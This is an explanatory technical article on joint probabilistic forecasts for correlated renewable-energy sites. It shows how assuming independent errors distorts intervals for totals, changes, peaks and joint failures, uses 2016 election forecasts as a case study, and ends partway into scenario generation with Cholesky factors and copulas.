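# Joint Probabilistic Forecasts for Correlated Sites: The Bias from Assuming Independence and Covariance-Based Scenario Generation

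## Marginal forecasts, joint forecasts and why errors are correlated

A joint probabilistic forecast is a single probability distribution over many quantities, such as tomorrow's hourly output at every solar plant in a region. Separate forecasts for each plant and hour give the chance that any one plant falls short, but not the chance that many fall short together. Forecasters need the joint distribution to give probabilities for a total, a maximum or the change from one hour to the next. Most of the research on joint forecasts comes from wind power, solar power and weather forecasting, where the same weather affects many places.

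*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic data for 751 solar sites in the area of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. For each site and each hour of the next day, the data include 99 quantiles, which are the output levels that the site should stay below with probability 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. A grid operator bases its decisions on the output of the whole fleet, so it needs the same 99 quantiles for the total.

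Point forecasts can be added across sites to get the expected total, but probabilities can't be combined this way. If two sites each have a 5% chance of producing less than 20 MW, the chance that both do so can be anything from zero to 5%. It is 0.25% if the sites are independent. The site forecasts alone don't determine the correct value, and assuming the wrong one can cause large errors. In *CoCopula* (2026), the same group (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues) later added up forecasts for 1,149 solar sites in three US power systems as if the sites' errors were independent. The resulting 90% intervals contained the actual total only 13% to 26% of the time, depending on the system.

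### The basic terms

A marginal forecast is the probability distribution of one plant's output at one hour, such as noon tomorrow, considered separately from other plants and hours. If the 5% quantile is 20 MW and the 95% quantile is 80 MW, the range from 20 to 80 MW is a 90% prediction interval. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a point forecast of 60 MW and an output of 52 MW give an error of −8 MW.

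Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast interval. Suppose a forecaster issues a 90% interval on each of 200 days. If 180 outcomes fall inside their intervals, coverage is 90%, as it should be. If only 120 do, coverage is 60% and the intervals are too narrow.

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole distribution. It is u = F(x), where F is the forecast distribution function and x is the outcome. If the forecast gave a 30% chance of less than 50 MW and the plant produced 50 MW, the PIT value is 0.3. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values over many days are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the values pile up near 0 and 1, outcomes are landing in the tails too often, which again suggests that the forecast distributions are too narrow.

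PIT values also put errors on a common scale, which matters more for joint forecasts. Ludkovski, Swindle and Grannan (2022), in *Large Scale Probabilistic Simulation of Renewables Production*, examined solar and wind farms in Texas and found that the typical error size depends on the forecast. Solar errors are small when the forecast is for nearly full sun, and wind errors are small when it is for nearly no wind. An 8 MW error may therefore be routine on a day of broken cloud but unusual on a clear day. The PIT accounts for this difference because it measures each outcome against that day's forecast distribution.

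A joint forecast covers all sites and hours together, and in practice it is usually given as scenarios. Each scenario is one draw from the joint forecast. For the 751 MISO sites and 24 hours, a scenario is a table of 18,024 numbers describing one possible version of tomorrow. Adding up all the sites' values for an hour gives one possible total for that hour. A thousand scenarios give a thousand possible totals, from which the operator can read off quantiles.

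Covariance and correlation describe how two errors move together. Suppose the forecasts for two plants are each off by +10 or −10 MW, equally often, and err in the same direction on three days out of four. The product of the two errors is +100 on those days and −100 on the rest, and its average, 50, is the covariance. When errors do not average zero, the forecaster subtracts their means first. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, both 10 MW, gives a correlation of 0.5. The covariance matrix is the table of covariances for every pair of sites, with the variances on its diagonal. For 751 sites at a single hour, it covers 281,625 different pairs.

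### Correlated outcomes and correlated errors

A forecaster can compute correlations between the sites' outcomes or between their forecast errors. The answers may be far apart, and a joint forecast needs the errors. An invented day at two neighbouring solar plants, each with the same forecast, makes the point:

| Hour | Forecast for each plant (MW) | Output of A | Output of B | Error of A | Error of B |
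|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 40 | 42 | 41 | +2 | +1 |
| 12:00 | 80 | 78 | 81 | −2 | +1 |
| 15:00 | 60 | 59 | 59 | −1 | −1 |
| 18:00 | 10 | 11 | 9 | +1 | −1 |

The two outputs have a correlation above 0.99 because both follow the sun, but the forecast errors have a correlation of exactly zero. The forecast already includes everything that the plants share, so the remaining uncertainty at A is unrelated to that at B.

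This effect is strong in real solar data. *The Sensitivity of Power System Expansion Models* (2020), a study of simulated European grids, found that solar output stays correlated over even longer distances than wind output, because the sun rises and sets at about the same time over large areas. Since this daily cycle is predictable, researchers remove it before they estimate anything. In *On the simulation of aggregated solar PV forecast errors* (2018), Nuño, Koivisto and colleagues divided both measurements and forecasts of regional solar power in Belgium, Germany and Italy by the output expected under a cloudless sky. Ludkovski and colleagues stretched and rescaled each day to match the daylight hours and maximum output of the day they wanted to simulate. They also report that conditioning on the forecast materially changes the dependence between sites. Tail dependence, the limiting chance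 that one site is extreme given that another is equally extreme, is much weaker than it is between raw outputs.

Error correlation, then, depends on the forecast as well as the weather. A Japanese study, *Cross-Correlation of Photovoltaic Output Fluctuation in Power System Operation* (2013), estimated a lower limit for the system-wide solar forecast error under two assumptions. If forecasts cover only a few places, say one per prefecture, the fluctuations that neighbouring plants share stay in the errors, and the system-wide error is large. Forecasting a large number of sites removes the shared part, so the system-wide error is small. Real systems presumably fall between these two cases. An operator who changes forecast vendors should therefore not expect the old error correlations to hold.

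### Where error correlation comes from

Even good forecasts miss some of the weather that sites share, so their errors remain correlated. In *Modeling of spatial dependence in wind power forecast uncertainty*, Papaefthymiou and Pinson (2008) contrast two kinds of error. A forecast may miss a local effect in one area, which is unlikely to be related to the error on the other side of the region. Or it may get the timing of a large weather front wrong. If the front is forecast to reach the coast at three in the afternoon but arrives at noon, output at every wind farm in its path will differ from the forecast, mostly in the same direction.

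Papaefthymiou and Pinson measured these correlations in western Denmark, using almost two years of forecasts for more than 2.1 GW of wind power grouped into five zones. The rank correlations of the errors, which are computed on the order of the values instead of the values themselves, ran from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. They were higher between neighbouring zones, especially those lying north and south of each other, the direction in which fronts usually cross the region. Papaefthymiou and Pinson attribute the lower correlations between distant zones to travel time. A front that reaches the north earlier than forecast may not reach the south until later, so a correlation between errors at the same hour misses the connection. Correlations also rose with the look-ahead time, which they explain by forecasting systems making more similar systematic errors the further ahead they go.

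The correlation between forecast errors also declines with distance in solar data. Lorenz, Hurka and colleagues, in *Qualified Forecast of Ensemble Power Production by Spatially Dispersed Grid-Connected PV Systems*, compared forecasts with hourly output from 460 German solar installations between April and October 2007. They found that the correlation between two installations' errors fell roughly exponentially with the distance between them. The root mean square error was 112 watts per kilowatt of capacity for a single installation, 63 for the average of an area about 220 km across, and 52 for all of Germany. Averaging across the country therefore cancelled just over half of the error. It would have reduced the figure to about 5 if the errors of 460 equally large installations had been independent, and left it at 112 if they had been identical.

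Forecast error depends on where the sites are as well as how many there are. When Lorenz and colleagues picked subsets of 50 installations, the average error was 50 watts per kilowatt for subsets spread evenly over Germany and 60 for subsets that reproduced the actual concentration of installations in the south.

The correlation weakens over longer distances. Nuño and colleagues found that it tended to be slightly negative between areas more than about 700 km apart. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (Manoharan, 2026), which covers nine European countries and the four German transmission zones, reports typical error correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between zones. A result for neighbouring plants may therefore not carry over to neighbouring countries.

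Distance is also only a rough guide to how correlated two sites' errors are. Li and Ludkovski (2024), in *Probabilistic Spatiotemporal Modeling of Day-Ahead Wind Power Generation with Input-Warped Gaussian Processes*, studied the errors of day-ahead forecasts at 181 Texas wind farms. Closer farms generally had more similar errors, but the similarity varied widely among pairs the same distance apart. Terrain is a likely reason, since two farms on mountains need not behave like two on a plain.

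Errors persist over time for much the same reasons. A front that arrives later than forecast causes errors for several hours, and a bank of cloud missing from the forecast at ten is probably still missing at eleven. In the Texas data, the correlation between a farm's errors at different hours of the same day dropped quickly as the gap grew to 8 or 10 hours, then rose again beyond 12. Nuño and colleagues likewise found a peak in the correlation of European solar errors at a gap of 24 hours, so some errors recur at the same time each day.

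The pattern of error correlation also changes over time. Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2009), in *From probabilistic forecasts to statistical scenarios of short-term wind power production*, tracked the covariance between errors at different look-ahead times at a 21 MW Danish wind farm. The covariance generally fell sharply as two look-ahead times moved apart. At one point early in the record, however, errors for all horizons between 12 and 32 hours were highly correlated, and about three months later this high correlation had disappeared. They suspected that the weather forecasts were missing a daily cycle in the local wind.

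### Marginals first, dependence afterwards

Forecasts for one place and one hour at a time became common first, and methods for joining them followed. By 2008 wind forecasters had several ways to produce a distribution for each location and look-ahead time. The two Danish studies took those distributions as given and then added the dependence, between zones in one case and between hours in the other. Weather forecasters took a similar route. Möller, Lenkoski and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas*, corrected five weather quantities separately and then restored the lost dependence with a Gaussian copula, which a later section explains step by step. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) instead took the dependence from the ensemble, a set of parallel runs of the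 weather model. For wind power, Bessa (2015), in *From Marginal to Simultaneous Prediction Intervals of Wind Power*, used scenarios to build intervals meant to contain a whole run of hours at once. *COBASE* (2025) describes calibrating each forecast separately and then adding dependence as the state of the art in weather forecasting. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) still follows this order, but warns that separate calibration can distort or remove existing dependence. The order has lasted partly because different vendors may supply the forecasts for different sites. Even the Texas wind dataset, which took months of supercomputer time to produce, came with a standard deviation for each farm and no measure of joint uncertainty.

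### The two naive baselines

Somebody who has only the marginal forecasts and needs a total can take one of two shortcuts, and later sections use both as yardsticks.

The independent baseline draws a value from each marginal forecast separately and adds the draws up, so a high draw at one site doesn't make a high draw at another more likely. Manoharan built this baseline from scenarios made of real past errors, in which each row holds the errors of all zones at the same moment. He then shuffled each zone's column separately, which removed the link between zones but kept each zone's set of values, so the marginal forecasts didn't change.

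The summed-quantile baseline adds the sites' quantiles at the same level, so the 75% quantile of the total is the sum of the sites' 75% quantiles. This amounts to assuming perfect positive dependence, where every site has the same PIT value on any given day. If one plant's output falls at its 5% quantile, for example, so does every other plant's.

Two plants like the one above each have a normally distributed forecast with a 90% interval from 20 to 80 MW. Summing the quantiles gives a 90% interval for the total of 40 to 160 MW. Independent draws give a narrower interval, about 58 to 142 MW, because a surplus at one plant often offsets a shortfall at the other. If the errors follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval is about 48 to 152 MW. The difference between the first two methods grows with the number of plants, and with 100 plants the summed-quantile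 interval is ten times as wide as the independent one.

Most cases with positively correlated errors fall between the two baselines, which makes the baselines useful as approximate bounds. They are not strict limits, because where errors are negatively correlated, as between some distant solar regions in Europe, even the interval that assumes independence is too wide.

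## What independence does to totals, changes, peaks and joint events

For two plants whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, assuming independence makes the interval for the total about a fifth too narrow. With more plants, the interval can be several times too narrow. For the change from one hour to the next, however, assuming independence between hours makes the interval too wide. The direction of the bias depends on the quantity being forecast, and a forecaster can often work it out in advance.

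### Totals

One formula covers every weighted sum of errors. Call the errors e₁, …, eₙ, each with mean zero, and the weights w₁, …, wₙ. For a fleet total, every weight is 1. Squaring the weighted sum gives a term wᵢwⱼeᵢeⱼ for every i and j, including each site paired with itself. The average of eᵢeⱼ is the covariance Σᵢⱼ, so the variance of the sum is the total of wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ over all i and j. In matrix notation this is

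Var(w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ) = w′Σw,

where w is the column of weights, w′ is the same list as a row, and Σ is the covariance matrix.

A forecaster who assumes independence keeps the variances (i = j) and sets all the other covariances to zero. The variance is therefore off by the sum of the terms with i ≠ j. The independent baseline is too narrow if that sum is positive and too wide if it is negative. When all the errors are positively correlated, the baseline is too narrow for weights of the same sign and too wide for two weights of opposite sign, as in a difference.

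If every site has the same error standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the matrix contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². The variance of the total is then

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If 100 sites each have an error standard deviation of 10 MW and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the 100 variances add up to 10,000 and the 9,900 covariances, at 10 each, add up to 99,000. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of 109,000, or about 330 MW, while assuming independence gives 100 MW. If the errors are normal, a nominal 90% interval based on the 100 MW figure covers only about 38% of outcomes. The summed-quantile baseline overstates the standard deviation, at 1,000 MW.

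A correlation of 0.1 is easy to dismiss. It means that one site's error explains 1% of the variance of another's, which nobody would notice on a scatter plot of two sites. It does this much damage because there are so many pairs, and the damage grows with the fleet:

| Sites | True standard deviation of total (MW) | Under independence (MW) | Ratio | Coverage of nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
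| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 10 | 44 | 32 | 1.4 | 77% |
| 100 | 330 | 100 | 3.3 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 3,176 | 316 | 10.0 | 13% |

The average error per site shows why. Independent errors cancel as the fleet grows, so the standard deviation of their average falls towards zero. Errors that the sites share don't cancel, so the standard deviation of the average can't fall below σ√ρ, which is 3.2 MW here. With 100 sites it is already 3.3 MW. Adding another 900 sites barely reduces it, but the standard deviation calculated under independence keeps shrinking. Coverage as low as in the last row also occurs in real solar fleets, as a later section shows.

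The same formula gives a rough estimate of the average correlation in the German solar data from the previous section. If the 460 installations were equally large and equally hard to forecast, the fall in error from 112 to 52 watts per kilowatt would imply a value of about 0.21.

### Changes

The change between two hours is a weighted sum with weights +1 and −1. If both hours have error standard deviation σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the error in the change is

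σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.9 and σ = 10 MW, the difference between two hourly errors has a standard deviation of 4.5 MW. Assuming independence gives 14.1 MW, about 3.2 times as much. A forecast that is 8 MW too high at ten o'clock is probably about 8 MW too high at eleven as well, so most of the error cancels in the difference. If the forecaster draws each hour separately, the scenarios jump between hours more than real output does, and an operator who plans for those jumps may hold more reserve than necessary. Differences between places behave the same way, including the pressure differences in weather forecasting that the section on estimating the covariance matrix discusses.

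One set of independent scenarios can understate the uncertainty in a total and overstate it in a change. For the same two hours, the standard deviation of the summed error is 19.5 MW, but independence again gives 14.1 MW. A battery operator who used these scenarios would underestimate the risk in the energy available over the two hours and overestimate the risk in the change between them.

The two biases can also offset each other. Suppose the 100 sites above have a correlation of 0.1 between sites and 0.9 between successive hours, and that the correlation between one site now and another site an hour later is the product, 0.09. The hourly change in the fleet total then has a standard deviation of about 148 MW. Scenarios that are independent across both sites and hours give nearly the same figure, 141 MW, because ignoring the correlation between sites makes it too small and ignoring the correlation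 between hours makes it too large. A forecaster who checked only the fleet's hourly changes would not notice that the intervals for the total cover 38% of outcomes instead of 90%.

### Peaks

The variance formula doesn't apply to the maximum over a horizon, because the maximum isn't a weighted sum. Suppose 24 hours have the same forecast and an error standard deviation of 10 MW each. If the errors are independent, each hour is a separate chance of a large error, and the largest of the 24 errors averages about 19.5 MW. If every pair of hours has a correlation of 0.5, the average falls to 13.8 MW. With perfect correlation, all 24 errors are equal, so the largest is the same as any other and averages zero.

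For normal errors, the bias affects the whole distribution of the peak as well as its average. Slepian's inequality implies that if correlations rise while the marginals stay the same, the maximum becomes less likely to exceed any given level. The independent baseline therefore puts every quantile of the peak too high and, by symmetry, every quantile of the lowest hour's value too low.

The size of the bias depends on how many hours could plausibly contain the peak. At a solar plant on a clear day, only an hour or two around noon can, so correlation between hours matters little. Load or wind forecasts with a long flat stretch are more prone to the bias. For the peak of a fleet total, ignoring the correlation between sites works in the opposite direction because it makes the spread in each hour too small, and this can outweigh the effect of treating hours as independent.

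### Joint events

Suppose a site "fails" when its output falls below its 10% quantile. Two independent sites both fail on 1% of days. If their errors are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, both fail on about 3.2% of days. Put differently, when one site fails, the other's chance of failing rises from 10% to 32%. (Other kinds of dependence with the same correlation give other figures, which a later section covers.)

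The chance that at least one site fails moves the other way. It equals 10% + 10% minus the chance that both fail, so it drops from 19% under independence to 16.8%. With ten sites the contrast is much sharper:

| Event | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two sites fail | 1% | 3.2% |
| At least one of two fails | 19% | 16.8% |
| All ten sites fail | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 600 |
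| At least one of ten fails | 65% | 40% |
| Average number of failures among ten | 1 | 1 |

Correlation bunches failures together without changing their average number, so there are more days with none and more days with many. Someone planning a backup plant for the whole region cares about the days with many failures, and the independent baseline makes those look far too rare. The same baseline overestimates how often at least one site fails, so someone who sends out a repair crew whenever any site fails would schedule too many crews.

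### When independence does no harm

The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means whatever the dependence, so computing an expected total doesn't require correlations. Quantities that involve a single site at a single hour don't require them either, since they depend only on the marginal forecast. But the expected peak depends on correlation, as shown above, and so does the expected cost of shortfalls when the cost starts only below some level of fleet output.

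Independence is also acceptable if a forecaster has tested the errors and found them uncorrelated, but the test has to suit the number of sites. For a total, independence is a good approximation only if (n − 1)ρ is small compared with 1. With 100 sites, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the true standard deviation 1.4 times the independent one and cuts the coverage of a 90% interval to about 76%. A year of daily errors estimates a single correlation only to within about 0.05, so tests of individual pairs would miss it. A better test is to add up the past errors of all the sites and compare the variance of that total with the sum of the site variances. For peaks and joint events, even zero correlation may not be enough, because uncorrelated errors can still be dependent if they aren't jointly normal.

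Negative correlation reverses these biases. If two sites' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 MW and their correlation is −0.5, the total's standard deviation is 10 MW, compared with 14.1 MW under independence. The independent baseline is then too wide for the total and too narrow for the difference, and it overstates the chance that both sites fail together. In a large fleet, however, the average correlation can't be strongly negative, because the total's variance can't be negative. For n equally uncertain sites with average correlation ρ, this requires 1 + (n − 1)ρ ≥ 0, so with 100 sites ρ can't go below about −0.01. Strong negative correlation therefore matters mainly for a few sites or regions.

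### The 2016 US presidential election

Election forecasts have the same structure, with states in place of sites and polling errors in place of weather errors. Each US state has electoral votes roughly in proportion to its population and almost always awards them all to the winner. A candidate needs 270 of the 538, so the forecaster has to add up uncertain results across states.

In November 2016, forecasters who relied on much the same polls published very different chances that Hillary Clinton would beat Donald Trump. UC Press lists the figures for FiveThirtyEight, the *New York Times* blog The Upshot, HuffPost and the Princeton Election Consortium. The fifth comes from Drew Linzer, who forecast the election for Daily Kos Elections and wrote a post-mortem, Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*

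| Forecast | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% |
| The Upshot | 85% |
| Daily Kos Elections | 88% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 93% or 99% |
| HuffPost | 98% |

Sam Wang's Princeton forecast has two figures because UC Press gives 99%, while *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016), published on election day, gave 93% after a revision to the assumed polling error.

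Trump won 306 electoral votes on election day. According to Votamatic, every poll-based model had Clinton winning the same set of states, worth 323 electoral votes. The forecasters disagreed mainly about how wrong the polls could be and whether they could be wrong everywhere at once.

FiveThirtyEight allowed for a large shared error. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) describes this error as a random overall bias that affects every state. The error in state s is b + uₛ, where b is common to all states and uₛ is local. If b has standard deviation τ and each uₛ has standard deviation ν, the correlation between any two states' errors is τ²/(τ² + ν²). FiveThirtyEight also made states with similar populations move together. One simulation might shift the Hispanic vote a few points towards the Republican, and another might shift the Mormon vote towards the Democrat.

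In a Princeton Election Consortium post-mortem, Wang blamed the size of the Princeton model's correlated error. Wang wrote that it was less than a percentage point on election eve, compared with about four at FiveThirtyEight, although both had very similar margins for Clinton. Wang had set the parameter months earlier, when it seemed minor. The model's win probability did include a swing shared by all states, but the swing was too small. Princeton's daily snapshot of the Electoral College assumed independence, as a reader pointed out under Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20*.

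We can check this explanation against the published numbers. Wang's final projection put Clinton's "Meta-Margin" at 2.2 points, which is how far off the polls would have to be in every state to produce a tie in the Electoral College. With an assumed error of 1.1 points, Clinton's lead was two standard deviations, or a 98% chance of winning under a normal distribution. The published 93% matches a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The same t distribution gives 82% if the shared error is 2 points and 69% if it is 4 points. The 69% is close to FiveThirtyEight's 71%, so the size of the shared error can account for nearly all of the gap between the two forecasts.

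In a later email to a *New York Times* reporter, also posted on the Princeton Election Consortium site, Wang wrote that assuming a shared error of 2 points would have given Clinton a 68% chance of winning. That figure is wrong because he took the Meta-Margin to be 1.1 points, which was actually the error assumed on election day. A margin of 1.1 gives about 68%, but the published margin of 2.2 gives 82%.

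The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) described a similar mistake from election night, when he and a colleague, Kremp, updated a forecast with estimates from early-voting tallies. Their model included correlated errors between states, though the correlations were perhaps too weak, and treated the errors in the early-voting estimates as independent. It therefore treated several estimates that erred in the same direction as separate confirmations, and the forecast went close to 100% for Clinton.

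Natalie Jackson, who built the HuffPost forecast, wrote that the model's structure was sound and blamed the polls instead, but conceded that Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, had been right to warn that polls could all err in the same direction. Jackson's defence of the model is hard to accept in full. Bad polls explain why Clinton was the favourite, but not why HuffPost gave her a 98% chance when FiveThirtyEight, which also had the bad polls, gave her 71%.

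The three states where Trump's wins surprised people most show most clearly how much the joint assumption matters. According to Chance's *Epic Fail?*, FiveThirtyEight's polls-only forecast on the morning of the election gave him a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the states were independent, his chance of winning all three would be the product of these, 0.8%. Under perfect dependence it would be 16.5%. A normal model with a correlation of 0.75 between each pair, a value chosen here only for illustration, gives about 9%.

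#### Separating correlation from other causes

The published forecasts differed in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of correlation. Volkening, Linder and colleagues changed the noise within a single model (*Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, 2018). They adapted equations for the spread of disease to Democratic and Republican voting intentions, fitted them to 2016 polls and simulated the election 10,000 times. Trump won about 5% of the simulations when the noise was independent in each state, and about 21% when noise of the same strength was correlated between states with similar shares of Black, Hispanic or non-college-educated residents.

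An indexing error in an earlier version of that study matched states with the wrong demographics, and correcting it left the results much the same. Volkening and colleagues suggest that the presence of correlation mattered more than its exact pattern. Wang argued similarly in replies to readers that one uniform swing is enough for the national probability, and that state-by-state detail mainly helps with individual states.

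In *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) measured the effect of assuming independence in the 2024 election while keeping every state's win probability the same. They estimated how ten states moved together from polls, economic data and prediction-market prices, and assigned all the other contests to the favourite. As of 25 October, Trump had an 84.2% chance of beating Kamala Harris, which rose to 96.8% when they made the states independent. Harris averaged 240 electoral votes in both cases, 30 short of the 270 needed to win. But independence cut the standard deviation from 26.4 to 13.4, so the gap grew from 1.1 standard deviations to 2.2. Assuming independence understates an underdog's chances because an underdog needs several unlikely results to happen together.

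Correlation can't explain why the polls were wrong. In 2016 Trump's margin was on average 5 points better than in the polling averages. Averaging more polls would not have removed the error. Averaging works only when polls err for different reasons, and almost all the swing-state polls had overstated Clinton's support, by two to six points (Quanta Magazine, 2016). *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, a review by a committee of polling researchers (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues), points to voters who decided late and to polls that included too many college graduates without correcting for it. Either problem can bias many states' polls in the same direction. A better joint model would have widened the range of outcomes but still made Clinton the favourite.

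Some forecasts also had marginals that were too narrow. An analysis in The Conversation found that HuffPost's predictions for individual states were similar to those of FiveThirtyEight and The Upshot, but overconfident. Using the right correlations would therefore have removed only part of the overconfidence in HuffPost's 98% forecast.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 71% was the right number either. When he won again in 2024, the calculation with independent states had given him a higher probability than the one with correlated states. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that ten elections in 50 states don't amount to 500 independent tests of a forecast, because the states' errors are correlated. The case for modelling the correlation rests mostly on the evidence that state polls miss in the same direction, and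 much less on which forecast came closest in a given year.

#### Covariance between states in later models

Reuning and Dooley (2024) found in a survey that by 2024 most prominent election forecasts included correlation between states, either in the model of the polls or in the simulations. Silver's *2024 presidential election model methodology update* (2024) describes computing this correlation from religious, demographic, geographic and political variables, with separate categories added that year for Black evangelical, Jewish and Muslim voters.

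*The Economist*'s model uses an explicit covariance matrix. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, started from the correlations between states in past results and in characteristics such as education. They set negative correlations to zero and added a constant to every entry, so that all states tend to move together. The model uses a scaled version of the same matrix for polling errors. They chose the details to give reasonable state and national swings because there was too little data to determine them, with 1,225 pairs among fifty states and only one presidential election every four years. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) recounts that some of the team's initial choices were flawed. The team noticed some of the errors only after the forecast went live, when certain intervals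 looked implausible, and had to explain the changes in public.

Implausible combinations in a forecast's simulations can also expose a problem. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), Gelman looked at the simulations in which Trump won California, a safe Democratic state. Trump won the election in only 60% of them, although a Republican who carries California should be winning almost everywhere. Gelman conjectured that FiveThirtyEight had added independent, wide-tailed errors to each state. Such errors can shift one state's result without shifting the others, which makes extreme results in single states too common and too weakly correlated with results elsewhere.

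*Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2025) tests how much the choices in *The Economist*'s election model matter, using data up to two weeks before the 2016 election. The model's correlation matrix gives a weight of 3/4 to a pattern based on demographics and 1/4 to a uniform correlation between all states, a split nobody had systematically validated. Raising the uniform share to about a half made the distribution of electoral votes more concentrated. The rule for totals suggests the opposite, but it assumes fixed marginals. In this model the matrix also determines how far polls in one state change the estimates for the others, so the marginals change with it.

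They also shifted the expected shared polling error away from zero, by an amount that would make an even race poll at roughly 51% to 49%. That was enough to move a substantial number of electoral votes. The model can't detect such an error from the polls, because comparing polls doesn't reveal a lean they all share.

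## Generating correlated scenarios step by step

A forecaster with marginal forecasts and a record of past errors can generate correlated scenarios with a few lines of code. It is worth checking first whether the errors are dependent.

### Checking for dependence first

Each pair of quantities needs two measurements. The correlation of past errors describes the centre of the distribution. For the tails, the forecaster can count the days on which both errors were extreme and divide by the count expected under independence. Over 1,000 days, two independent errors should both be in their lowest 10% on about 10 days. If this happens on 32 days, the ratio is 3.2, as expected for jointly normal errors with a correlation of 0.5. When the errors are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about 3, so a ratio between 0.4 and 1.6 is no evidence of dependence.

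Kley-Holsteg (2026), in *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, ran this kind of check for a German drinking water supplier that has to decide when to run its pumps. Water demand is uncertain, and so are the day-ahead price at which the supplier buys power and the imbalance price at which it settles any difference between purchase and use. For each pair of the three, Kley-Holsteg computed the ordinary correlation of the errors, a rank correlation, a coefficient that also picks up nonlinear dependence, and a measure of joint movement in the tails. Dependence was weak overall, especially between water demand and either price.

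Kley-Holsteg treated water demand as independent of prices, pairing the first of 1,000 simulated demand paths with the first price path, the second with the second, and so on. The day-ahead and imbalance prices remain linked because the imbalance price model takes the simulated day-ahead price as an input. Each of the 24 hourly day-ahead prices has its own model, and a Gaussian copula models the dependence between them.

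This is a reasonable use of independence. Only two links are missing, so small correlations can't add up as they do in a large fleet. But the check compared errors only at the same hour, so it would miss a delayed link, and the errors came from the data used to fit the models. Weak dependence may also matter more here than it seems, because the imbalance cost is a price times an amount of energy, and the model requires the energy imbalances to average zero. The expected imbalance cost therefore equals the covariance between price and imbalance, and assuming independence sets the part that comes from demand errors to zero.

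The same check can also rule out independence. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the power use of a 448-GPU computing cluster up to 24 hours ahead. The forecast errors at successive time steps had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on step length.

### Adding normal errors to a point forecast

The simplest way to make correlated scenarios is to add a random error to the point forecast:

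x = m + e, with e drawn from N(0, Σ).

Here m is the list of point forecasts, Σ is the covariance matrix of past errors, and N(0, Σ) is the multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ.

Random number generators produce independent normal values, so the forecaster has to correlate them. The usual tool is the Cholesky factor of Σ, a matrix L with zeros above the diagonal that satisfies LL′ = Σ. If ε is a list of independent standard normal values, then e = Lε has covariance matrix LL′, which is Σ. For two errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, this gives

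e₁ = σ₁ε₁

e₂ = σ₂(ρε₁ + √(1 − ρ²) ε₂).

The second error is generated by mixing the random value used for the first error with a new one. The higher the correlation, the less weight the new value gets.

Energy studies still use additive normal errors. *A Scenario-based Stochastic Model of using BESS-based Virtual Transmission Lines* (2025) adds normal noise to solar and wind profiles. The standard deviation for solar is 0.05 in the middle of the day, 0.02 in the early morning and evening, and zero at night.

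Koepele, Wallington and colleagues (2026), in *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts*, use the method in reverse. They start from known weather and energy demand at a university building in Zürich and subtract simulated errors to get artificial forecasts, which they use to size the building's solar panels, battery, heat pump and heat store. Each error is the sum of the forecast revisions still to come, and they draw these revisions from a multivariate normal distribution with a Cholesky factor. The correlation between revisions is multiplied by 0.78 for each two-hour step between them, so it is 0.37 at eight hours. They did not fit these numbers to real forecasts, because they wanted to vary the size and persistence of the errors and see how the best design changed. Additive normal errors suit that purpose well because they are controlled by only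 two parameters.

The method is less suitable for forecasting the output of a wind farm, which can't fall below zero or exceed the farm's capacity. *Smooth Pinball Neural Network for Probabilistic Forecasting of Wind Power* (2017) points out that the distribution of future wind power may also be skewed and heavy-tailed. If the point forecast is 5 MW and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 10 MW, output is negative in 31% of scenarios. Koepele and colleagues met the same problem and replaced negative values with zero, noting that their forecasts are unbiased only before this step. In the wind farm example, this replacement raises the average output from 5 MW to about 7 MW. For 100 such farms, it raises the average total from 500 MW to about 698 MW, because the bias adds up across farms while random errors partly cancel.

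A fixed Σ also gives every day the same spread, whatever the weather. Koepele and colleagues partly correct this by scaling the errors with a typical daily profile, so that solar errors shrink towards sunrise and sunset. A good marginal forecast for each site and hour provides better information than this profile, but a forecaster who already has one makes no use of that information when adding errors this way.

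### The Gaussian copula

A theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959 allows a forecaster to keep the marginal forecasts and add the dependence separately. It states that any joint distribution function F can be written as

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)),

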